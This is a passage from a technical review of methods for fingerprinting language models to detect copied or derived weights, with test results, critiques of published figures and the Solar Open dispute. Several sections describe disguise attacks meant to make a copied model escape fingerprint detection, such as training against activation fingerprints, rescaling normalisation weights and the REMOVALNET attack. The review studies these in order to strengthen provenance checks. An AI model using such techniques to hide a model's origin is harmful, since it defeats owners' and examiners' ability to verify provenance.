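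TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but its true error rate may not be zero. If a method wrongly matches a fraction p of unrelated pairs, the chance that it gets all N independent pairs right is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 3/N, this chance is about 5%, so researchers often take 3/N as the highest error rate reasonably consistent with seeing no errors.

For 672 pairs, the limit is 3/672, or about 0.45%. Someone looking for copies on a model-sharing site may test thousands of models, and at a rate of 0.45%, 10,000 unrelated models would produce 45 false matches. If the site also held 20 real copies and the method found them all, fewer than a third of the 65 matches would be real.

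The calculation also wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent. The 14 source models are among the 56 candidates, so some pairs, such as Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, appear twice with the same score. Counting each pair once leaves 588 pairs, which raises the limit to 0.51%.

A bigger problem is that all the models come from seven families. Eight versions of Llama-3.1-8b are likely to get similar scores when compared with any version of Falcon3-7b. Seven families can form only 21 pairs. If all comparisons between the same two families gave the same result, the experiment would amount to 21 tests, and no errors in 21 tests is consistent with a false-match rate as high as 13%. This calculation is pessimistic, but there may be even fewer than 21 independent tests, since three of the families are Qwen models from one developer.

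Zeng and colleagues accounted for shared models by repeatedly drawing whole suspects, or whole families, at random from their data and recalculating the results. This shows how much the results depend on a few suspects or families. Their own method, BReF, compares how small changes to a question shift a model's probabilities for four answers. It ranked every parent first, by an average margin of 0.11. The 95% range for that margin was 0.053 to 0.177 when they resampled suspects, and a wider 0.054 to 0.216 when they resampled families.

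Resampling can't show how uncertain a result is when the method made no errors, because every resample will also contain none. BReF separated all the parent pairs from the pairs in different families, so resampling gave a range of 1.0000 to 1.0000 for the area under its curve. The next unrelated model could still score higher than a parent.

### Choosing the control models

DeepJudge trains 24 unrelated networks to set its threshold. Few people can afford to train 24 large language models, so an examiner usually has to rely on published ones.

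One simple rule is to accept a match only if the suspect scores higher with the source than every control model does. If the suspect is an unrelated model of the same kind as six controls, each of the seven is equally likely to score highest, so the risk of a false match is one in seven. With 19 controls the risk is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. The controls should be trained separately, because ten fine-tuned versions of the same model add little more than one.

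The rule works only if the controls are similar enough to an innocent suspect. If the suspect has the source's architecture and its developer says they trained it from scratch on similar data, a control with a different design and older data is too easy to tell apart from the source. The best available controls may be models that share the source's architecture, such as Amber for Llama-2-7b, or other models that the source's developer trained separately. The hardest control so far is Zhang and colleagues' separate training run on the 1.5-Pints data, which scored 0.76 to 0.79. If the suspect specialises in mathematics, some of the controls should too, because similar fine-tuning may also make models more alike.

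The examiner has to test the controls exactly as they test the suspect, using the same texts, token, layer and code. If they report the best match from a search across the suspect's layers, they have to run the same search on each control and use its best match too. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores, and the highest will be well above a typical one even if the models are unrelated. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random data, the highest score rose as they added layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately didn't fix this, so they had to repeat the whole search on shuffled data.

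The owner of the source model shouldn't be able to choose the inputs after seeing the suspect model. *SELF* describes how someone could search for tokens that make two unrelated models appear similar under ICS, without changing either model. Fixing the inputs and the cut-off in advance prevents this, provided the examiner then checks the cut-off on a second set of unrelated models, as Luan and colleagues did for DeepJudge.

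## What retraining, pruning, merging and disguise do to a fingerprint

A threshold that rejects unrelated models is useful only if altered copies still pass it. Ordinary changes to language models usually leave at least one activation fingerprint largely intact, although pruning and rounding the weights lower the scores more than further training does. The effect of deliberate disguise is harder to judge, because most of the people who tested it on language models had designed the fingerprints themselves.

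Tang and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models, each a source model and a model derived from it. The last column gives the REEF scores that Zhang and colleagues published earlier for the same pairs.

| Derived model | PCS | ICS | REEF | CREF | AttnDiff | TrFP | REEF in the earlier report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7b after further training** | | | | | | | |
| Llama-2-finance-7b (5 million tokens) | 0.9980 | 0.9943 | 0.9978 | 0.9946 | 0.9989 | 0.9996 | 0.9950 |
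| Vicuna-1.5-7b (370 million) | 0.9986 | 0.9941 | 0.9997 | 0.9992 | 0.9987 | 0.9998 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7b (1.8 billion) | 0.9996 | 0.9993 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 0.9975 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b (13 billion) | 0.9276 | 0.4626 | 0.9993 | 0.9897 | 0.9968 | 0.9995 | 0.9974 |
| CodeLlama-7b (500 billion) | 0.5333 | 0.0175 | 0.9950 | 0.9959 | 0.9864 | 0.9993 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7b (700 billion) | 0.5081 | 0.0159 | 0.9979 | 0.9964 | 0.9831 | 0.9995 | 0.9962 |
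| **Llama-2-7b after pruning** | | | | | | | |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3b, pruned only | 0.0233 | 0.4504 | 0.6742 | 0.7116 | 0.9903 | 0.8840 | 0.9368 |
| The same, retrained | 0.0223 | 0.2894 | 0.5726 | 0.9439 | 0.9922 | 0.8854 | 0.9676 |
| The same, then tuned on ShareGPT | 0.0223 | 0.2893 | 0.4235 | 0.6939 | 0.9912 | 0.8846 | 0.9710 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7b, pruned only | 0.0299 | 0.5721 | 0.6310 | 0.7354 | 0.9942 | 0.9095 | 0.9278 |
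| The same, retrained | 0.0281 | 0.4070 | 0.6741 | 0.9637 | 0.9945 | 0.9098 | 0.9701 |
| The same, then tuned on ShareGPT | 0.0281 | 0.4041 | 0.9992 | 0.9981 | 0.9945 | 0.9996 | 0.9991 |
| **Quantised with GPTQ** | | | | | | | |
| Falcon3-7b | – | 0.9993 | 0.8393 | 0.8131 | 0.9882 | 0.9196 | – |
| OLMo-2-7b | – | 0.0070 | 0.8544 | 0.9111 | 0.9820 | 0.8924 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7b | – | 0.9795 | 0.7254 | 0.7389 | 0.9894 | 0.8286 | – |
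| **EvoLLM-JP-7b, against each model merged into it** | | | | | | | |
| Shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | 0.9993 | 0.9543 | 0.9252 | 0.9525 | 0.9940 | 0.8002 | 0.9635 |
| WizardMath-7b-1.1 | 0.9988 | 0.9296 | 0.9082 | 0.9611 | 0.9955 | 0.8063 | 0.9526 |
| Abel-7b-002 | 0.9988 | 0.9294 | 0.8865 | 0.9680 | 0.9966 | 0.8100 | 0.9374 |

### Further training

Llemma had the most further training in the table, 700 billion tokens, or about a third of the 2 trillion used to train Llama-2-7b. This total includes the 500 billion used to train CodeLlama, the model Llemma was built from. Even so, REEF stays above 0.99 in both reports, and the other three activation methods stay above 0.98.

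Scores from the two weight methods fall much further. PCS drops to about 0.5, which is still strong evidence of descent because unrelated pairs averaged 0.034. ICS drops to 0.0159, close to the unrelated average of 0.003.

Retraining changes the weights substantially. *SELF* (2025) measured the first eight layers of two Llama-2-7b derivatives and found that the query weights, W_Q, had changed 13 to 20 times as much in CodeLlama as in the more lightly trained Llama-2-7b-chat.

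A layer can still arrange texts much as before, because a weight affects the arrangement only if the input it multiplies varies between texts. Suppose the middle units of the small network from the first section have a third input that is 0 for every probe, so their weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If further training changes the first unit's weights to (1, 0, 2), the cosine similarity between the layer's old and new weights falls to 0.58. But every activation stays the same, so CKA is still 1.

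A layer's activations in a real model vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so weights that act on the other directions can change without much effect. Training also tends to correct changes that worsen the model's predictions, leaving in place those that don't affect them.

Some of REEF's stability may also come from structure that any capable language model learns. Separately trained models averaged 0.69 on corrected CKA, so further training may help to preserve structure that isn't specific to the source model. This is less of a problem for Llama-2-7b than for newer models. *SELF* reports REEF scores of only 0.19 to 0.24 between Llama-2-7b and seven unrelated models on TruthfulQA, far below the scores for Llama-2-7b's fine-tuned copies.

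A CKA score near 1 can hide a noticeable change. *AttnDiff* includes a proof that if two centred tables of similarities differ by a fraction ε of the first table's size, and ε is less than 1, then

1 − CKA ≤ 2ε²

AttnDiff's tables for Llama-2-7b and Llemma differ by 17.7%. That guarantees a score of at least 0.937, and the actual score in that test was 0.986.

ICS probably falls faster than PCS because it multiplies several weight matrices together. If two matrices each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with their originals, and the changes are unrelated, their product has a cosine similarity of only about 0.49 with the original product. The choice of layers may matter too, because ICS uses the last two.

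*SELF* proposes a fingerprint from the first eight layers instead. It multiplies each layer's query and key matrices together in two ways and takes the largest singular values and eigenvalues of the products. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their values. The most altered copy was 11.3 closer to its source than the nearest unrelated model was when the fingerprint used the first eight layers, but 10.3 further away when it used the last eight.

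### Fine-tuning scores that need checking

Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.0250 for WizardMath, probably because of the misaligned weights described in the first section. *AttnDiff* reports 0.9965, and the retest gave 0.9996. For Llemma, Zhang and colleagues report 0.0098, while *AttnDiff* and the retest both give about 0.51. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PCS stops working after as little as 1.8 billion tokens is therefore probably wrong. *SELF* repeats the low figures from their paper, so they aren't a second measurement.

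The ICS scores are harder to reconcile. For Llemma, Zhang and colleagues report 0.2257, *AttnDiff* reports 0.5104, and Tang and colleagues report 0.0159. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the *AttnDiff* score would correctly identify Llemma as a copy.

TrFP's scores for Llama-2-7b look surprisingly high. Llemma scored 0.9995 after 700 billion tokens of further training. Copies of two other models with their units shuffled scored only about 0.997, even though shuffling should have introduced only rounding errors.

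A few texts that produce extreme activations could explain this. TrFP subtracts each layer's average over all the texts. If the total distance is 1,000 for one of 200 texts and about 5 for the rest, the average is about 10, so subtracting it gives about −5 for each of the other 199. A second model with the same extreme text would then appear to match the first on nearly all of them. Such a text would also dominate REEF's table of similarities. Repeating the test without the most extreme texts would show whether this happened.

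### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets scattered weights to zero and leaves the matrices the same size. Zhang and colleagues tested three copies of Llama-2-7b pruned this way, and PCS, ICS and REEF all gave similarity scores above 0.94.

Structured pruning removes whole units, attention heads or layers. The Sheared-Llama models are copies of Llama-2-7b pruned this way to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, then retrained and tuned on ShareGPT, a set of instruction data. PCS fails on these copies because their matrices no longer correspond to the original's. Its scores of 0.02 to 0.03 are no higher than the average for unrelated models. DeepJudge's neuron distances also rose more after pruning than after fine-tuning.

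Zhang and colleagues report REEF scores between 0.9278 and 0.9991 for the six Sheared-Llama models, but Tang and colleagues report scores between 0.4235 and 0.9992. In the retest, an examiner using the 0.5 cut-off would have missed the 1.3b ShareGPT model, a genuine derivative. The differences in procedure discussed in the previous section may explain the discrepancy. AttnDiff scored at least 0.99 on all six models and TrFP at least 0.88.

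The 2.7b ShareGPT model needs checking in both reports. In the retest, its parent has a REEF similarity of 0.6741 to Llama-2-7b, but the tuned model scores 0.9992. These scores correspond to angles of 47.6 and 2.3 degrees, so the tuned model's CKA with its parent should be between 0.64 and 0.70. A short round of instruction tuning is unlikely to move a model that far from its parent, and almost exactly back to Llama-2-7b.

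The weights show no such change. PCS is 0.0281 before and after the tuning, and ICS falls only from 0.4070 to 0.4041. One or both teams may have recorded activations from the wrong model, or the published file may be unusual. Excluding this model lowers TrFP's average for the pruned models from 0.912 to 0.895.

Zhang and colleagues also pruned Llama-2-7b themselves, without retraining it. They report that REEF still recognised copies that had lost up to 90% of their weights or 27 of their 32 layers. But some copies had extremely high perplexity, meaning they predicted text very badly, and there is little practical value in recognising a model that no longer works.

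*SELF* judges whether a pruned model is still useful by its perplexity on a standard text collection, and treats 60 as unacceptable for a modern model. Llama-2-7b exceeded that limit when the researchers pruned about a quarter of it, but its fingerprint distance was still below 24, the threshold for identifying a copy. The pruned-only Sheared-Llama-1.3b came closer to the threshold, with a distance of 23.25.

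### Quantisation

PCS can't directly compare models quantised with GPTQ, a common method, because GPTQ files store weights in a different form. ICS works well on two of the three quantised models in the table but scores only 0.0070 between OLMo-2-7b and its quantised copy. Tang and colleagues don't explain this failure. TrFP and AttnDiff still identify that copy, with scores of 0.8924 and 0.9820.

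REEF gives Qwen3-1.7b and its quantised copy a similarity score of 0.7254. This counts as a correct identification at a cut-off of 0.5, but unrelated pairs in the retest averaged 0.728, so the score alone is almost no evidence that one model descends from the other. Quantisation also lowered TrFP's scores, but the lowest was 0.8286, far above TrFP's average of 0.248 for unrelated pairs.

*SELF* reports very small distances for quantised copies, of 0.0041 for Qwen2.5-7b and 0.0156 for Llama-2-7b. However, each model's four-bit and eight-bit copies have the same distance to four decimal places, even though rounding to four bits should change the weights much more than rounding to eight. The program may have read the attention weights before rounding them, in which case we can learn little about quantisation from these figures.

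### Merging

One way to merge models with the same architecture is to take a weighted average of their weights. EvoLLM-JP-7b combines three models this way, and every method in the table gives it a score of at least 0.80 with each of them. TrFP's scores are the lowest. Tang and colleagues suggest that a merged model's path from layer to layer differs somewhat from that of each original model.

These scores don't show that a method can identify all three ingredients, because the ingredients are all fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7b. Zhang and colleagues also compared EvoLLM-JP with Mistral-7b itself, and REEF gave that pair 0.9516, which is between its scores for the ingredients. Another Mistral derivative that was never merged into the model might score just as high. To prove that a particular ingredient was present, an examiner would need such derivatives as controls.

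A merge can also contain too little of a source model for fingerprinting methods to detect. *SELF* compared three methods on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models. All three missed dot-v2.7, which includes only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "distribution merging" for training one model on the output probabilities of several others. The merged model Fusellm-7b has a PCS of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7b, so it is essentially Llama-2-7b after further training. OpenLlama and MPT-7b contributed outputs but no weights, so REEF's moderate scores with them can't show that Fusellm-7b inherited anything from their layers. The reported ICS values again differ. Zhang and colleagues give 0.1043 for Fusellm-7b and Llama-2-7b, while *AttnDiff* gives 0.9986, which fits the PCS much better.

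The REEF scores reported for FuseChat-7b, a second case of distribution merging, are probably a copying error. Zhang and colleagues list scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 with its three source models, which have 20 billion or more weights. They list the same three scores, in the same order, for the three Sheared-Llama-2.7b models. They conclude from the FuseChat scores that only REEF can trace a merged model to sources of different sizes, but that conclusion has no support until someone measures the scores again.

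### Distillation

For fingerprinting, a student that starts from the source's weights is much like any other fine-tuned copy. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its large model, DeepSeek-R1. *SELF* reports distances of 3.4 to 4.8 between three of these students and the Qwen or Llama models they started from, well under the threshold of 24. These matches show which model supplied the weights, but not that DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers.

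*AttnDiff* reports scores of 0.9873 and 0.9998 for two distilled models. Their names suggest that they, too, started from the weights of the models the paper compares them with, Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-2-7b.

A student trained from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, so PCS and ICS cannot link the two. A high REEF score would be poor evidence of distillation, since separate training on the same data can also produce one.

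### Shuffled weights

Tang and colleagues shuffled the units of Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-3.1-8b in several ways, three times each. When they combined every kind of shuffle, PCS fell to 0.09 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. ICS stayed at 1.0000, REEF and CREF stayed above 0.999, and AttnDiff and TrFP stayed above 0.995.

Zhang and colleagues' permutation test is less informative. They shuffled the recorded activations as well as the weights, so the CKA was certain to be 1. They also report that the score from a method based on the models' outputs fell from a perfect match to 0. A shuffle that kept the models working would have left those outputs unchanged, so the procedure seems to have altered the models. This may also explain the low ICS score for Llama-2-7b.

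Other rearrangements mix the attention weights so that the effects cancel out. *SELF* tested this on OPT-1.3b, a small language model. The weights changed greatly, but the fingerprint moved by at most 0.026.

Zhang and colleagues also tested scaling, but only by multiplying everything by 0.8. They didn't test unequal scaling, which can lower CKA.

### Training a model to escape its fingerprint

Zhang and colleagues claim that nobody can escape REEF by fine-tuning a model without ruining it. They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-1.3b with an objective that rewarded outputs unlike the original's. Its similarity to the original didn't fall when they combined this objective with ordinary training, and when they used the objective alone, the model answered with strings such as "and and and".

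REEF compares activations inside the model, but the objective in this experiment was applied to the model's outputs. Pushing a working model's outputs away from what they were will damage it, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone could change the activations and keep the model useful.

*AttnDiff* describes a simulated attack that left the model usable. A Gemma-2 model was trained for 96 steps to suppress the attention changes that the fingerprint measures. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 prompt pairs, the score on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, just below AttnDiff's average for unrelated pairs of models in the retest. The model's perplexity improved from 27.7 to 22.0, while ordinary fine-tuning brought it below 20.

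The disguise worked poorly on prompts that the attacker hadn't seen. Across runs, the score was at least 0.935 on unseen pairs from the same set and at least 0.988 on a new set. Knowing more pairs didn't help the attacker within the same 96 steps. With 48 known pairs, the score on those pairs was 0.917.

Tang and colleagues found a larger gap between texts the attacker knew and texts the attacker didn't. They trained Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b for 1,000 steps to lower the models' TrFP similarity to the originals. The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, on the attacker's texts, but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's private texts. Stronger attacks harmed the models more but lowered the score on the private texts only a little further.

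In the test, the attacker used TruthfulQA and the owner used ToxiGen. Both datasets are public, so an owner who follows this example can keep secret only which texts they selected. The experiment doesn't show how well the disguise would work on the owner's texts if the attacker's texts resembled them more closely.

*SELF* computes its fingerprint from weights alone, so it has no secret inputs. It tested the fingerprint by training Llama-2-7b directly against it, averaging the results over four runs. The distance from the original model stayed below 17, within the threshold of 24, even when the trained model's predictions had become unacceptably bad. When *SELF* trained the model to imitate Qwen2.5-7b's fingerprint, it remained about 6 from Llama-2-7b and 53 from Qwen.

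All four groups tested their own fingerprints, so each had an interest in the attack failing, and each chose the attacker's objective and how long the training lasted. A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, or a longer one that still takes much less compute than training a new model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks need further study.

In *REMOVALNET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) altered image classifiers specifically to defeat fingerprinting. Existing methods, including DeepJudge, marked the altered classifiers as unrelated to their sources in every trial. The classifiers lost less than four percentage points of accuracy, and the attackers had no access to the owner's test inputs.

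The study didn't test REEF, TrFP or any large language model, so it doesn't show that either method would fail. But DeepJudge had also looked robust when its own developers tested it on fine-tuned and pruned copies, which is a good reason to treat the language-model results as provisional.

### When a fingerprint is lost

A copy that scores below a cut-off can still be recognisable. If unrelated models all score below 0.1, a score of 0.4 is still good evidence of descent. A copy can also pass a cut-off with a score that an unrelated model could easily get, as the quantised Qwen3-1.7b does under REEF.

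Yao and colleagues count a fingerprint as removed when a copy's average distance from its source exceeds a threshold based on separately trained networks. This is better than a fixed cut-off, but a copy just past the threshold may still be closer to the source than most separately trained networks are.

A fingerprint should count as completely lost only if the copy's scores are indistinguishable from those of separately trained models with the same design and purpose, even on inputs the attacker has never seen. The copy should also work nearly as well as the source and cost far less to make than a newly trained replacement, because otherwise the attacker gains little by copying.

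Yao and colleagues' altered CIFAR-10 classifiers come close to this standard. On DeepJudge's layer output distance, two sets of them averaged 12.6 and 8.4 from the source network, compared with 10.7 for separately trained networks and no more than 0.02 for ordinary fine-tuned copies.

One method may detect a fingerprint that another misses. PCS can't distinguish the Sheared-Llama models from unrelated ones, but AttnDiff gives them similarity scores of at least 0.99. An examiner who suspects a disguise therefore has reason to use more than one method.

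Researchers can detect partial loss of a fingerprint by capping the share of unrelated models that a method may wrongly match, then measuring the share of related models it finds. *SELF* does this on LeafBench with a cap of 1%. ICS found 88.8% of the related models, REEF found 62.7%, and SELF's own method found 97.9%.

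## Checking a match against other evidence and stating what it shows

A high activation score can be good evidence that two models share trained weights, but it doesn't show how they came to share them. To establish that, an examiner needs evidence such as release dates, training records and comparisons with other models. When activations are ambiguous, a separate test of the weights can confirm a match or cast doubt on it.

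### Direction, common parents and false activations

CKA, PCS, AttnDiff and TrFP give the same score whichever model comes first in the formula, so a high score doesn't show which model was derived from the other. Vicuna's score with Llama-2-7b would be just as high if Meta had made Llama-2-7b from Vicuna. Publication dates usually settle which came from which, although a leaked model such as Miqu can appear in public before its source does.

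Both models may also descend from a third, as Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat do from Llama-2-7b. An examiner who has all three can measure the straight-line distances between their weights. If the two rounds of fine-tuning changed the weights in unrelated directions, the changes are nearly at right angles. If one model is 3 units from the parent and the other is 4, they should be about 5 units apart. But the distances would be the same if the supposed parent had been fine-tuned from the first model, and the second model from the supposed parent. The distances therefore show which model comes between the other two, and that model isn't necessarily the oldest.

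*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined Pangu-Pro-MoE, a Huawei model that was the subject of a dispute, and found it most similar to OpenMath-Nemotron-14B and Qwen2.5-14B. OpenMath-Nemotron-14B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, so the closest match could be a sibling rather than a parent. The researchers called the result a potential connection that needed further evidence.

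An examiner who runs the suspect's file knows where the activations come from. A company that keeps its weights private might instead offer to run the probe inputs itself and send back the activations, but it could use a different model. Keeping the inputs secret doesn't prevent this, because the company has to receive them to run them.

ZEN, a tool from Georgia Tech, takes a snapshot of a running system's memory, so the examiner does not have to rely on the host's report. It extracts the model's mathematical structure and code and compares them with a database of open-source models. In a test on 21 models, it traced every customised model to its original, including some that differed from theirs by more than 83%. The examiner still needs access to the machine's memory, which an uncooperative host is unlikely to give.

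### Fingerprints from the spectrum of the weights

Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, needs no probe inputs. It uses singular values, the pattern strengths that AttnDiff takes from attention tables, but calculates them from the weights. For each layer it multiplies the attention matrices in pairs:

M_qk = W_Q W_Kᵀ and M_vo = W_V W_O

W_V and W_O determine what information a token passes on, while W_Q and W_K determine how strongly tokens draw on each other.

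Comparing the products protects against a simple disguise. Suppose W_Q and W_K are diagonal matrices, with 1 and 2 on the diagonal of W_Q and 3 and 1 on that of W_K. Someone could multiply the first column of W_Q by 10 and divide the first column of W_K by 10. The singular values of W_Q would change from 2 and 1 to 10 and 2, but those of the product would still be 3 and 2, and the model would work as before.

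GhostSpec then compares the models in four steps:

1. Keep only the largest singular values of each product. The number depends on the effective rank, which measures how many patterns matter. Two equal singular values have an effective rank of 2, while 3 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.75.
2. Rescale the remaining values so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0.
3. Calculate the average squared difference between every layer of one model and every layer of the other.
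4. Pair the layers in order so that the total difference is as small as possible, with a penalty for each layer skipped.

The last step suits copies with added or missing layers better than TrFP's pairing by relative depth, because it can skip layers anywhere in the model. A formula then turns the average difference along the best path into a similarity score, which is about 0.976 for identical models.

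Large singular values should survive fine-tuning because a small change to a matrix changes them only slightly. Adding ΔM to a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔM. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work that found fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values.

Their results for Mistral-7b include the kind of case in which an examiner would want a second method.

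| Model compared with Mistral-7b | Relation | REEF | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Fine-tuned | 0.8949 | 0.9760 |
| Triunvirato-7b | Merged | 0.8538 | 0.9759 |
| Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B | Layers added | 0.8495 | 0.9758 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | Unrelated | 0.8301 | 0.0581 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated | 0.7473 | 0.0083 |

REEF scores the unrelated Yi model only 0.02 below a genuine derivative, while GhostSpec scores it 0.92 below. GhostSpec distinguished OPT-6.7b less clearly, giving this unrelated model a score of 0.5025 with Llama-2-7b.

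GhostSpec got one of the 55 pairs wrong, giving it an F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches, of 0.9867. A lighter version, which compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer, got two wrong. Wang and colleagues chose each method's cut-off to give the best result on these same pairs, so error rates on new models could be higher.

*SELF* builds its fingerprint from the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn.) Reordering the model's units reorders the rows and columns of the first product, which doesn't change its singular values, and has no effect on the second product. Mixing the columns of W_Q and W_K so that the effects cancel in the first product leaves that product unchanged, and changes the second product but not its eigenvalues.

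The fingerprint has 4,096 numbers, 256 of each kind for each of the first eight layers. In the main test, derived models were less than 21 from their sources, and ten unrelated models were more than 34 away. *SELF* set its threshold of 24 after these distances were measured. The two kinds of number aren't independent evidence of a match, because the eigenvalues of the second product are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the first.

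The proofs for both methods leave out one other way to disguise a model. Before each attention layer, a model rescales its units by stored factors (normalisation weights). Someone could double one factor and halve the query, key and value weights applied to that unit. The model would work as before, but both spectra would change. An examiner can keep the spectra from changing by multiplying the factors into the matrices before calculating them.

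A matching spectrum is also weaker evidence than matching weights. Singular values measure how strong a matrix's patterns are but not what the patterns are, so two very different matrices can have identical singular values. Training settings such as the penalty on large weights probably affect the spectrum too. The unrelated models in *SELF*'s main test came from other developers, who used their own data and settings. Models trained separately with the same recipe might have more similar spectra, and the two 1.5-Pints models that were hard for REEF would be a good test of this.

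### The dispute over Solar Open

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, publicly accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had built Solar Open for a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights.

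Upstage replied the next day with a public briefing for about 70 officials and industry representatives. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, according to Digital Today. Asia Business Daily reports that Kim also called the similarity a statistical illusion and said that these weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model. Ko apologised after the briefing.

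Normalisation weights are mostly positive, so two lists of them can have a high cosine similarity even when their patterns differ. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. After subtracting each list's mean, the similarity is −1. CKA's centring step prevents the same mistake with activations.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with this correction and two control models. The controls were INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either model in the dispute.

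| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A single unrelated control would have exposed the problem before anyone made an accusation. The corrected score still doesn't prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch, because shuffling the units of a copied model would also bring the score close to zero. Sionic AI acknowledges that normalisation weights alone can't decide the question.

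The training records are more useful here because they cover the period in dispute. If a developer starts from someone else's weights, the earliest checkpoints should closely resemble that model. A developer who starts from random weights can show the model's performance improving from chance level. Fabricating a consistent series of checkpoints and logs for a model of 100 billion weights would be difficult, especially at short notice.

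Two weeks later, the ministry running the project eliminated another participant, Naver Cloud. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the reason was the origin of the weights in an encoder, a component that converts input into a form the main model can use. The origin of part of a model can therefore decide a case even if the developer trained the rest.

### Choosing a parent from a list

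Sometimes the examiner already knows that a model was derived from another and wants to find that parent. In *Neural Lineage*, Yu and Wang (2024) developed two methods for choosing the parent from a list of image models.

One method predicts what fine-tuning would have done to each candidate's outputs. If θ_p and θ_c are the weights of a candidate parent and the child, the prediction is

f̄_p(x) = f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x) (θ_c − θ_p)

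The formula predicts the child's output by multiplying the gradient, ∇f_p, by the actual weight differences between the child and the candidate parent, then adding the result to the candidate's output. If the candidate is the true parent, the prediction should be close to the child's real output, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the small network from the first section, changing its first middle unit's weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and that unit's outgoing weight from 3 to 3.1. For the input (0, 1), the child outputs 1.31. One candidate parent is the original network, and another is the network from the section on matching neurons, whose middle units have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both compute 3x₁ + x₂, so both output 1 and their outputs can't show which is the parent. Their predicted outputs after fine-tuning differ, however. The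 original network's prediction is 1.3 and the other candidate's is 2.3, so the closer prediction identifies the original network as the parent.

Yu and Wang compare predicted and actual outputs or activations using a standard similarity measure, such as CKA. They then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and choose the most likely candidate. The formula subtracts one model's weights from the other's, so the two sets of weights must correspond.

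In their other method, Yu and Wang train a neural network to recognise the changes that fine-tuning causes. This detector takes the weights, activations or both from the child and the candidates, and outputs a probability for each candidate. In a demonstration with 300 models, it identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. In another, Yu and Wang assembled a vision transformer from layers of several published models and fine-tuned the result. The detector found the origin of every layer, although it gave one correct answer a probability of only 37%.

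Some candidate will rank first even if the true parent isn't on the list, so an examiner needs a separate test with unrelated models as controls. The same problem arises when tracing a student model to its teacher.

### When only the outputs are available

Most customers of a commercial model see only its outputs. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, tested output-based fingerprints for image classifiers on two existing benchmarks. They compared each fingerprint with a simple method of their own, which finds images that the source model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. Most of the published fingerprints did no better than this method.

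They named their method the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but unhappy ones are unhappy in their own way. Good classifiers give the same right answers, so shared mistakes are more revealing. An exact copy always passes. For a different model, the chance that it gives another answer on one of the source's mistakes is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

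where α and α′ are the accuracies of the source and suspect, and δ is the share of all inputs on which they disagree. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs, the result is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10, or 50%. Several mistakes can then distinguish the models much better than one.

Godinot and colleagues scored each method by the share of copies it detected while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of unrelated models. The simple method equalled the best published fingerprints on two of the three datasets and beat them on the third. They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks. A sophisticated fingerprint may still be better at detecting copies that these benchmarks don't include.

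Output-based methods for language models have had similar difficulties. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one method gave Llama-2-7b and the unrelated OPT-6.7b a perfect score of 1.0000, and another scored Llama-2-7b and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.9967. BReF did better, but it needs the model's answer probabilities, which many services don't reveal.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia's Nemotron models are useful for testing fingerprinting methods because Nvidia publishes what it made them from. Some started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and some from Nvidia's own. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results of two fingerprinting methods matched these records. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and VAIL, which develops model fingerprints, so both firms benefit if the methods look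 useful.

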